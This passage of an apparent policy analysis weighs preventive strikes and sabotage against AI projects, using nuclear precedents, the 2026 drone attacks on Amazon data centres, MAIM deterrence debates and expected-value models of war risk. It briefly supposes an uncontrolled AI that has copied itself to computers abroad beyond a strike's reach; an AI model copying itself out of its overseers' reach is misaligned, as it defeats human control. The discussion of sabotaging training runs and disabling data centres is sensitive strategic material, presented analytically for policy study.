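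| Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran, June 2025 | Destroy uranium enrichment | Severe damage to all three sites | Between a few months and two years | Uncertain; inspectors lost track of the uranium |

Supporters of preventive strikes most often cite Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor. In 1991 Dick Cheney, then US defence secretary, sent a satellite picture of the ruins to the man who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid, with a note thanking him for making the Gulf War easier. A 2011 study by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, based on Iraqi documents and interviews with the scientists involved, found that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme, which it had not had before.

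Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said the nuclear programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000 after the bombing. Some of his other claims about Iraqi weapons were wrong, so these figures may be unreliable too, but they fit Braut-Hegghammer's account. A war and years of intrusive inspections finally ended the programme.

Stuxnet was malicious software that damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 machines. American officials told the *New York Times* reporter David Sanger that it had set Iran back 18 months to two years. In 2013, the analyst Ivanka Barzashka compared such claims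 with inspectors' data and found that Iran's capacity to enrich uranium had grown over the same period. She thought the attack might even have helped Iran.

Barzashka's lower estimate deserves more weight because it rests on published measurements, while the officials' estimate depends on what Iran would have done otherwise, which no one can observe. The officials also had an interest in making the operation look successful. The software was useful partly because Iran did not know why its machines kept failing, and that advantage disappeared once researchers exposed the software.

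Covert sabotage of a training run would probably follow the same pattern. It might waste weeks of work, but once the developers noticed, they could return to an earlier saved copy of the model. An attack on the building could cause a longer delay. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attempted attack on an American data centre that would have put it out of action for months. The consultancy Gladstone AI reported the incident, relying on conversations with officials and data-centre operators, and did not name the company or the attacker.

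Israel's strike on Syria is the clearest success. US intelligence was confident that the building at al-Kibar was a reactor, but had low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because analysts had found no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, and Syria bulldozed the ruins and built over them. Syria had depended on North Korean help, had no industry that could make a replacement, and descended into civil war in 2011. Some of the effect credited to the strike may therefore have happened anyway because of the war.

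Assessments of the June 2025 strikes on Iran varied widely within weeks. President Trump announced that the American bombing on 22 June had "obliterated" three nuclear sites. A leaked preliminary report by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months. The CIA's director said rebuilding key facilities would take years, and the Pentagon later estimated a setback of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

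These estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because restarting a few centrifuges takes much less time than rebuilding an industry. If a small surviving effort could still be dangerous, an intervener mainly needs to know the restart time. The strikes also did not settle the political dispute, and by March 2026 the United States and Israel were bombing Iran again.

Attacks caused the longest delays where one building held the whole programme and the state could not replace it without outside help. A small state with a single imported cluster of AI chips would resemble Syria in this respect. China has many data centres, its own chipmakers and far more engineers than Iraq or Iran had, so a strike on one site there would probably cause a much shorter delay.

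### Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone came down near a third data centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power at the sites, according to Fortune (2026). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported that about 60 AWS services were down at first.

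Cloud companies divide each region into zones, separate data centres that can take over from one another if a building is lost. The attack defeated that arrangement by disabling two of the three zones in the Emirates at once and impairing one in Bahrain, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains. The outages disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery.

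The data centers took much longer to recover than the businesses that used them. Moho Amer's *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS had fully restored three services by 3 March, while more than a dozen remained disrupted. Amazon warned of a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 30 April, two months after the attack, AWS's UAE and Bahrain regions still could not support customers' applications. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) estimated that full recovery would take nearly half a year.

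Many customers had left long before that. The ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and the business news service EnterpriseAM were soon working again. EnterpriseAM moved its website to an AWS site in another country and restored the missing data by hand from its own computers. Others moved to Europe, the United States and Asia. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app was still down at that point, so moving was harder for some customers than for others.

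The public evidence doesn't establish that the attacks knocked American warfighting capabilities offline. TechRadar writes that they did, and takes the attacks as proof that strikes can neutralise AI systems. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Even if Claude had stopped responding in the Gulf, Anthropic would still have had the model.

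Iran was retaliating for strikes on its own territory and does not seem to have been trying to end anyone's AI programme. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that data centres will attract adversaries who want to hurt a rival, and the Gulf attacks fit that description well. They show that cheap weapons can disable an expensive building for months. They are weaker evidence of how strikes would affect training, because a large training run needs thousands of linked chips and cannot be moved as easily as a bank's app, which can run on a few ordinary servers.

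### How much depends on a few large sites

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how one country might build up its AI capability while a rival tries to degrade it. Clancy and Naugle work at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In their model, a country's power in AI depends on its total compute, which requires chips, electricity, water and skilled staff. Developers also need data to train new models. A shortage of any one can hold back the rest, and each takes a different amount of time to replace.

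The effects of an attack last longest when it removes what the target would find hardest to replace. That is probably chips for a state under export controls, but it may be electricity for a country that has plenty of chips and a strained power grid.

The model is qualitative and does not estimate the effect of losing a site, but Clancy and Naugle list 11 large AI data centres for which Epoch AI had complete figures in early 2026. Together they held about 3 million H100-equivalents, and ten of them are American. The table shows what would happen if the United States lost the largest of those ten and ran the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP training job from the earlier examples at its largest remaining site, at 40% utilisation.

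| American sites lost | Share of the ten sites' capacity left | H100-equivalents at the largest remaining site | Time for the training run there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 476,000 | 30 days |
| 3 | 51% | 281,000 | 52 days |
| 5 | 31% | 255,000 | 57 days |
| 8 | 6% | 110,000 | 132 days |
| 9 | 2% | 63,000 | 230 days |

Losing eight sites would remove 94% of this capacity, yet the run would still take only 132 days. The loss would have a much greater effect on the country's other AI work, because the country could do fewer experiments, serve far fewer users and run fewer copies of its models. Strikes on the largest sites would therefore be better at weakening a national AI industry than at preventing a particular training run.

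The country would have more left than the table shows, because the list omits smaller sites, sites with incomplete records and secret sites. The only Chinese site on the list held 168,000 H100-equivalents and could finish the run in 86 days. China has other sites, but American analysts know less about them, and an attacker could not strike any it had not found.

Power and cooling also limit where the work can move. Clancy and Naugle point out that dense racks of AI chips need more power than older data centres can deliver, and usually need liquid cooling, which is difficult to add to an existing building. Racks for training may draw 100 kilowatts or more, compared with 15 to 30 for inference. A state that lost its main training sites would therefore have to install its surviving chips at lower density in an ordinary server hall, find another modern site or build one.

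### What survives a strike

A state whose data centre is bombed may still have the finished AI model, whereas bombing a nuclear plant leaves its owner with knowledge and perhaps some material. Because the model's weights are a file, a government that feared an attack could keep copies in a dozen places. Iran may similarly have moved its enriched uranium before the American strikes, but it could not copy the uranium, so destroying the stockpile would have left it with none.

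This makes timing unusually important. A strike before the chips arrive, or early in a training run, denies the state a model it has not yet built, and comes closest to what Israel did at Osirak and al-Kibar. By the last weeks of training, the state may already have a saved copy that is nearly as capable as the final model. A strike after training destroys only the machines. If the system is uncontrolled and has copied itself to computers abroad, the strike may not reach the copy that poses the threat.

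If an attack destroyed 99% of the capacity at the Chinese site above, 1,680 H100s would still work. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 (2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight) would need about 40 of them, with some room to work. The remaining chips could run about 40 copies, each able to handle many tasks at once, which could be plenty for a hacking campaign. The same chips would need almost 24 years to complete the 145-day training run. Bombing is therefore far better at stopping training than at stopping use, and it may only slow a state that is already using AI to attack others.

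A state that had lost its own data centres might also move its work abroad by renting capacity in another country, as Amazon's customers in the Gulf did within days. Bombing the new site would mean attacking a country that might have done nothing wrong. If the host was friendly to the intervener, a request to the cloud company could achieve more than a strike, because foreign operators have reasons to comply. The problem would be much harder if the host was hostile or did not know who was renting the capacity.

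*DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk by the former Pentagon official Mark Beall, contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A nuclear programme needs enrichment plants and leaves radiological traces, while AGI needs compute, electricity and expertise, which already exist in dozens of facilities around the world. This is fair for chips in general, but it overstates how easily a state could hide the largest training runs, which still depend on a few conspicuous buildings.

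A state that expected an attack could depend less on these buildings by adopting the kind of resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend for the United States. Iraq's response to the strike on Osirak suggests that the first strike may achieve the most, since later targets are likely to be smaller, deeper underground and better hidden.

### Delay and rebuilding time

How long a strike delays a training run depends on how much capacity survives and how soon the state replaces the rest. Let *L* be the days of training left when the attack comes, measured at full capacity. Let *f* be the share of capacity that survives, and *R* the number of days needed to rebuild. If the state can resume at once from a saved copy, the delay is whichever of these is smaller:

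*L* × (1/*f* − 1) or *R* × (1 − *f*).

The left expression applies when the surviving chips finish the job before the rebuilding is complete. Otherwise, the new capacity arrives in time to help, and the right expression applies.

If an attack comes on day 45 of the 145-day run, 100 days of work remain. The state might replace its lost capacity in 120 days, roughly the fastest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far, or in a year, the planned construction time for the fastest gigawatt-scale site.

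| Capacity that survives | Delay if rebuilding takes 120 days | Delay if rebuilding takes 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 365 days |
| 25% | 90 days | 274 days |
| 50% | 60 days | 100 days |
| 90% | 11 days | 11 days |

A strike that leaves 90% of the capacity intact delays the state by 11 days, however slowly it rebuilds. That might be enough time to arrange a second strike or conclude a negotiation already under way, but it is a very small benefit given the risk of war. Near-total destruction delays the state by between four months and a year, comparable to the lower estimates for Iran.

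The 120-day column probably assumes a faster recovery than the attacked state could manage. Amazon expected to need nearly half a year, even though it is one of the richest companies in the world, can buy chips freely and lost only part of its capacity in the Gulf. Builders might also refuse to work on a site that could be bombed again. But a government that treated the project as a war effort could commandeer chips from commercial data centres. It would then not have to wait for chips, and might not have to wait for buildings either.

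Export controls could make a strike more effective by preventing the state from replacing the chips it lost. An embargo alone would leave its existing chips running. If a state had 100 days of work left at its original capacity and then lost 90% of its chips without being able to replace them, the work would take 1,000 days, a delay of 900 days. This is the most favourable case for an intervener. The intervener would have to know where nearly all the chips are and the embargo would have to hold, and the case applies much better to a country without a chip industry than to China.

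Better algorithms would shorten the delay. Suppose the state lost every chip and every saved copy, spent a year rebuilding and then restarted training from scratch. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of three each year, the new run would take 48 days instead of 145. The state would finish 413 days after the attack, rather than the 100 days it would have needed without one, a delay of 313 days. The shorter run would make up for all of the lost training time and some of the time spent rebuilding.

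The intervener could also strike again each time the state rebuilt. That would extend the delay, but each strike would require new intelligence about a programme the state was trying harder to hide, and would give the state another chance to hit back.

### Confirming that the programme has stopped

Satellites can show within hours that a data centre has burned or lost power. Only people on the ground could find out whether the work continues elsewhere, and the experience of inspectors in Iraq and Iran suggests they would struggle to do so.

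Iraq was about as favourable a case as inspectors could hope for. It had lost a war, and a Security Council resolution in April 1991 gave them the right to go anywhere. They soon learned that the bombing had missed a lot. Coalition planners had begun the Gulf War with two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors later identified more than 20, according to a survey commissioned by the US Air Force. Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme. In June 1991 inspectors photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away from a site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. That September inspectors found papers on bomb design, and Iraq held them in a Baghdad car park for four days because they refused to return the papers.

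The inspectors then destroyed the main facilities, but Iraq did not release a large collection of further documents until 1995, after the defection of Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes. By about 1998 the IAEA had found no sign that Iraq could still produce material for a bomb.

Inspectors could never prove that nothing remained of Iraq's nuclear programme, and four years without inspections, from December 1998, left room for new suspicions. After returning, they reported in March 2003 that they had found no evidence of a revived programme, but the United States and Britain invaded anyway. The inspectors were right. American investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. With full access and several years, inspectors could establish the truth about a large physical programme, but they couldn't make governments believe it.

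Inspectors in Iran lacked both full access and time. Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency ten days after the American bombing. It later let inspectors visit some sites that had not been attacked, but not the three most important ones. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile for five months. The strikes reduced the amount of enriched uranium Iran could make, but nobody outside the country could still say for certain where the existing stockpile was, although inspectors had known the location of most of it before the attacks.

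An attack on an AI programme could also leave foreign governments knowing less about its chips. Suppose inspectors had been monitoring a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents before it was bombed. They would have to count chips in the wreckage, and the state could claim that any missing chips had burned. If 10% were missing, 10,000 chips might be running somewhere else, enough to exceed the MIRI draft's training limit in about three days at 40% utilisation.

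Chips are still the best thing for inspectors to look for, since they are physical objects with sales records and serial numbers. Deleted models are much harder to verify. At al-Kibar, inspectors found uranium particles in 2008 even though Syria had cleared the site and put up a new building, and the IAEA concluded three years later that the original building had very likely been a reactor. A model leaves no such residue, so an official can erase one copy in front of inspectors and keep another, and no instrument can rule out a hidden copy.

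Inspectors could therefore confirm a halt on large training runs if they could account for nearly all the chips and keep watching them. To check a halt on use, they could at best show that the state lacked the hardware to run many copies. They would learn more if staff who knew where the copies were helped them, as inspectors did in Iraq after Kamel defected. They would also need permission to enter, which a government that had just been bombed might refuse.

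## Retaliation, deterrence and the risk of war

A government whose data centres have been destroyed in an attack may retaliate as well as refuse inspectors, and a rival that expects retaliation may decide not to attack. Supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) think the fear of attack can also discourage states from starting dangerous AI projects.

### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe the leading powers already deter one another, because any state that openly bid for AI dominance would have to expect sabotage from its rivals. They call this standoff MAIM and advise governments to make it safer by preparing for it deliberately.

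Rivals would have a motive to intervene whether or not the builder kept control of its superintelligence. A promise to use it only for peaceful purposes would do little to change that. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that such a promise from the United States would not reassure Russia.

They also think rivals have the means. Frontier training requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most AI companies have weak security against foreign spies, and powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it needs for the race.

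Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses on a ladder:

1. Espionage, to find out what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage that degrades training.
3. Open cyberattacks on AI infrastructure.
4. Physical attacks on data centres.
5. Threats against targets unrelated to AI, up to wider hostilities.

A government can escalate in steps to show growing alarm, which gives the target a chance to stop before things get worse. Covert sabotage is a poor warning, though, because the target may not realize it was attacked. Stuxnet worked best while Iran didn't know why its centrifuges kept failing, and a state might similarly blame its own engineers for a sabotaged training run.

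Hendrycks and Khoja say the standoff would be more stable if governments agreed on the steps of the ladder, tied threats of sabotage to specific national security interests, and kept discussing where the red lines lie. They say governments should also let rivals verify what they are doing, and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that the protection itself looks like an escalation. A minimal version of MAIM needs only spies and saboteurs, not a treaty, but the more stable versions need verification and enforcement. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can build something better.

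The condition about protection may be the hardest to meet. Security measures that protect a company's model weights from criminals also hinder foreign saboteurs, and no government is likely to tell its most valuable industry to leave itself unprotected.

### Why preventing differs from retaliating

Nuclear deterrence relies on punishment. Even after a successful attack, the victim can retaliate and leave the attacker worse off. MAIM relies mainly on making the forbidden project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel with mutual assured destruction was a teaching device, and that American action against Iran's nuclear programme is a closer comparison.

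A retaliating state can spend days working out who attacked it and still punish the right country, but a saboteur has to act before the project succeeds, on whatever evidence is available by then. Critics such as Mazarr therefore consider MAIM less stable than the nuclear standoff.

Denial also has a weakness as a deterrent that punishment lacks. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up under threat or its rivals sabotage it, so it might as well try to continue.

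A little arithmetic shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let *V* be the value of success to the state, *C* the cost of trying, and *s* the chance that the project survives. Trying pays when

*s* × *V* > *C*.

If success is worth 100 and trying costs 5, the state should try whenever it has more than a 5% chance of getting through. Its rivals would have to stop at least 95% of such projects to deter it. Now suppose that a failed attempt also brings a penalty *P*, such as years of sanctions. Trying then pays only when

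*s* × *V* > *C* + (1 − *s*) × *P*.

With a penalty of 30, the state needs a 27% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, so rivals can deter it by stopping 73% of attempts. The numbers are invented, but sabotage seems to deter much better when a penalty follows it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that won't give up. Early interventions would slow it down. If rivals reserved their worst threats for the riskiest methods, the state might choose safer ones. It would also have to divert money from research to protecting its data centres. But that protection would make the project more likely to survive, which weakens this last point.

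### Whether sabotage would come in time

David Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's treaty, doubts that sabotage would hurt a determined rival enough. He also thinks a red line at fully autonomous AI research would come too late, because superintelligence might by then be only days or weeks away.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections this stage lasts months to years, although on Gan's assumptions clear evidence of danger might come only in the last few months. They add that states could agree on an earlier red line if they could monitor each other better, but the tools for this are still years away.

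Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney question whether any state could get far enough ahead to justify these measures, since the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. They note that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both expect AI to speed up AI research greatly, and argue that governments can't base their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. This is a reasonable argument for taking precautions, but the two men's expectations are weak evidence that such a speedup will happen, because both lead firms that benefit if investors believe it will.

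Wildeford and Delaney also argue that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution of nuclear deterrence. One reply is that MAIM needs neither, because a state may hesitate to start a project that someone will sabotage, even if it never learns who did it. That is true of the decision to start, but attribution matters a great deal after an attack, because a government that has lost a data centre will look for someone to punish and may choose the wrong country.

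Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This limit matters most to an attacker trying to stop a superpower from using a finished model, since interrupting a single training run would take far fewer strikes. Mazarr also warns that whoever reached superintelligence first could use it to block the attack, which gives a threatened state a reason to act quickly.

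### Whether leaders would see the danger

MAIM deters only if leaders believe in it. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney breaks the argument into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
2. China will therefore sabotage the American project.
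3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

All three claims must hold for the threat to prevent a superintelligence. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all three would hold only 34% of the time. There would be a 51% chance that the first or second claim fails and the United States carries on without serious interference. There would be a 15% chance that only the third fails, in which case China attacks and the United States doesn't back down.

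Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis doubt that governments have enough foresight to consider aggressive measures in time. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI companies and that military cyber units routinely prepare attacks on foreign technology. They also expect Chinese analysts to understand the stakes as well as American analysts do.

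This shows that agencies could prepare options without much direction from above, but not that a president would use them. Mazarr's reading of the leaders suggests that a president would not. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, Delaney's first claim is currently false, and there is little deterrence.

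Leaders could change their minds quickly after a shock, but they would then be making their first threats in the middle of a crisis, without the years of discussion that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend.

### Whether the threats would keep the peace

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". They fear that rivals, unable to tell when the critical moment had come, would watch each other with growing paranoia until they reached a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted in Mazarr).

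Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and could even count as an act of war, while sabotage preserves a balance of power. Current law gives them little support, since training a model isn't an armed attack, but they expect norms to change once more officials understand the danger.

They also reply that the critics are really objecting to the race to superintelligence, which faulty intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make dangerous with or without MAIM. Without MAIM, they argue, a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war once it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

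They are right that the danger would exist anyway. But when a government announces that it may attack foreign data centres, some rivals will disperse and fortify their projects. The central question about MAIM is whether agreed steps and regular talks would outweigh that effect, and nobody has good evidence on it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyses the race as a series of games and finds that conditions for cooperation can appear once the games include dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. That fits the hope that deterrence might lead to agreement, although a game can't show that real governments would see the dangers in the same way.

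Much of this dispute is about facts. Researchers may eventually learn how fast automated AI research advances, and intelligence agencies can find out what foreign leaders believe. Engineers can estimate how quickly a damaged training run would recover. Better information would narrow these disagreements, though it may come too late to be useful.

The dispute over who is the aggressor would persist. It depends on whether a state may build something that could let it dominate others, if it has not yet dominated them, and on whether its rivals must wait until it does before acting. People who agreed on every fact could also disagree about how much risk of war to accept to avoid living under a foreign power.

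### RAND's study of preventive attack

RAND researchers examined the risk of war more systematically in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which takes the same approach as an earlier working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025). They assumed, for the sake of argument, that progress towards AGI continues, and asked how this would affect relations between states. They built a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, then applied it to three scenarios.

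Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, lists the four main variables:

- what kind of shift in the balance of power leaders expect
- how well the available forms of preventive action would work
- what those actions would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is coming anyway

An attack is most likely when a state expects to become much weaker than a hostile rival and thinks force would be worth using to prevent it. Effective options that take few resources, such as sabotage, would therefore make action more tempting, while a target's nuclear weapons would make it less tempting.

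The researchers concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is a problem for MAIM, in which the lagging state threatens the leader. A leader that already had AGI might have better weapons, more to lose and a shrinking period to use its advantage, so it could be the one that attacks. The threat of sabotage does little to restrain such a state, because its system already exists.

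A framework and three scenarios can help rank dangers but can't measure them. "Low" here is a judgement by experts, and even a low chance of war between nuclear powers may be too high.

In the study, the odds of attack depend heavily on what leaders believe. The odds are highest if leaders think AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. A leader who wrongly believed all of this would feel the same pressure as one who was correct.

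Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, described a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI might become may make an attack more likely, but staying silent would leave leaders unprepared. MAIM has the same problem, because its threats won't deter leaders who don't believe that superintelligence would be decisive, and leaders who do believe it are more likely to attack.

Another RAND project gives some evidence that beliefs affect decisions in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants advised the US government after a sudden development in AGI. Those who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. An exercise is much less frightening than a real crisis, so it is hard to know whether presidents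 would be bolder or more careful than the participants.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence") argues that uncertainty about what AGI would do might increase the pressure on leaders to act early, but might also discourage them from running great risks over a danger they can't see clearly.

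### Whether to strike or wait

A simple example shows how much can depend on one estimate. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that a rival's project will cause a loss that it values at 100. A strike would halve that chance, so it would save

0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15.

But the strike also carries a 20% chance of starting a war that the government values at 80, so it would cost

0.2 × 80 = 16.

The government should wait if it puts the chance of the loss at 30%, its original estimate, because a strike would prevent an expected loss of 15 but cause one of 16. If it put the chance at 40%, the strike would prevent an expected loss of 20 and still cause one of 16, so it should attack. The two options are equal at 32%, only two percentage points above the original estimate.

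No intelligence agency can measure such a probability to within two points. Suppose an agency's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of ten points. If the true chance were 30%, its estimate would exceed 32% about 42% of the time, and a government following the formula would then attack when it should have waited.

By the government's accounting, each of those mistakes is small, because striking at 30% is only one point worse than waiting. Large errors are far more serious. If officials put the chance at 40% when it was really 10%, they would launch a strike that prevented 5 points of harm and caused 16. If they put it at 20% when it was really 70%, they would forgo a strike that would have prevented 35 points of harm and caused 16. Officials can't use the formula to work out which mistake they are making.

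The other numbers are just as uncertain. This table shows how high the chance of loss would have to be before a strike was worthwhile, with the loss and the war still valued at 100 and 80:

| Share of the risk that the strike removes | 10% chance of war | 20% chance of war | 30% chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 64% | 96% |
| 50% | 16% | 32% | 48% |
| 75% | 11% | 21% | 32% |

A strike that leaves most of the target's computing capacity intact probably belongs in the top row or below it. Officials who plan an attack have strong reasons to assume it will work well, and may not notice that the whole decision depends on that assumption.

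A government may also attack because it fears being attacked first. Suppose that waiting leaves a 5% chance that the rival attacks first and starts the same war, and that striking now would remove this chance. That adds 0.05 × 80 = 4 to the expected loss the strike avoids, for a total of 19, and attacking looks better than waiting. The rival can make the same calculation. Each government might then attack because it expects the other to, even if neither thinks the AI project alone is worth a war. Rehman and colleagues worry about this instability.

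The calculation also leaves out the option of learning more. Suppose an inspection could establish whether the project would cause the loss. The government would then strike only in the 30% of cases where it would, gaining 50 − 16 = 34 in each, or 10.2 on average, compared with 0 for waiting and a loss of 1 for striking without inspecting. Real inspections are less conclusive and take time, but even a fairly good one would be worth more than any refinement of the original guess, provided the government still had time to respond afterwards.

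### Nuclear-armed and weaker targets

The harm of a war depends on the target, so a value of 80 won't fit every case. Suppose the state has no nuclear weapons and few ways to hit back, and the intervener sets the harm of a war with it at 20. At a 20% chance of war, the expected harm of a strike is 4, and the strike is worthwhile once the chance of loss exceeds 8%. If the target is instead a nuclear power, a strike might add a 2% chance of a nuclear exchange, with a harm of 1,000, to the original 20% chance of a conventional war, with a harm of 80. The expected harm would then be 16 + 20 = 36, and the chance of loss would have to exceed 72%.

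These figures help explain why past preventive strikes have been against countries such as Iraq and Syria. They also show a bad incentive, because a powerful state could convince itself to bomb a weak one on very thin evidence, while the states most likely to build superintelligence are the hardest to attack.

Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare, ask whether AGI will break the nuclear deterrence that helped keep the peace between the Cold War superpowers. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers the same question and the possibility that AGI would mainly spread destructive power to more people. In that case, the great powers' nuclear forces would still protect them from one another.

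A nuclear arsenal doesn't deter every attack. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, struck each other with missiles for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. The next month Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia responded with conventional attacks. So a limited strike on a Chinese or American data centre might not lead to nuclear war. But neither India nor Ukraine was trying to take away something its opponent saw as the key to its future power. A government that thought it was about to lose both that and its nuclear deterrent could respond very differently.

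Cyberattacks are not clearly safer than physical strikes. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly where that threshold is, and Hendrycks and Khoja consider this ambiguity a success. But a saboteur who cut the power to a data centre, and accidentally to the city around it, might cross the threshold unintentionally.

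Weaker states have other ways to retaliate. Syria did not retaliate after Israel destroyed its reactor in 2007, but Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar a day after the bombing of June 2025, and its drones hit commercial data centres in the Gulf the following March. A state attacked for misusing AI would presumably also have the AI. If it kept a copy of the model and a modest number of chips, it could use them to attack hospitals or banks in the attacker's country, which might be much easier to damage than a military target.

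In the longer term, every strike on a country without nuclear weapons also gives others a reason to acquire them or to seek protection from a country that has them. Even if the first strike is easy, a later one might be impossible because the next suspect has nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed protector.

### Limits on aims

A target has little reason to stop fighting if it believes its attacker wants to overthrow it. An intervener should therefore state what it wants and what it does not want, as the MIRI draft would require.

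Limited aims helped to end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States publicly promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. Each leader could show his own side that he had gained something.

Publicity can make a settlement harder. Israel did not admit to bombing the Syrian reactor until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria's government not to retaliate. If the target would lose face by backing down in public, a private statement of aims sent with the evidence might work better. Allies and the Security Council would need to see the statement too, because they could mistake an unexplained explosion for the start of a war.

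Promises also have to last. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, but in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. North Korea has cited this as a reason to keep its own weapons. A state that handed over its AI chips would worry about being attacked later, and a written pledge by its rivals not to attack, like the one Mazarr proposes for the United States and China, would only partly reassure it.

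### Terms for lifting measures

An intervener can offer to lift sanctions, export controls and bans on AI services in exchange for concessions. Because it can't undo an airstrike, it will have less to offer later if it begins with force, unless it has kept another measure in place that it is willing to lift.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a useful model for the exchange because its steps were specific and inspectors could check them. The parties agreed in July 2015 on what Iran had to do. In January 2016 inspectors confirmed that Iran had done it, and governments lifted the main nuclear sanctions the same day. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, which shows how quickly such a bargain can end.

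For AI, the terms would have to be ones that inspectors can verify. Requiring the state to give up a dangerous model is a poor condition because no one can prove that the last copy is gone. The intervener could restore the state's access to foreign AI services once inspectors had counted its large clusters, allow chip imports after several months of uninterrupted monitoring, and reimpose the restrictions automatically if inspectors lost access. It should settle these terms before a crisis, because a government told only to stop may conclude that the sanctions will continue whatever it does, and then has no reason to comply.

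### The US–China incident channel

None of this can work unless the two sides can talk. During the Cuban missile crisis, the US government took about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's longest messages. The superpowers set up a direct link between their capitals the following year.

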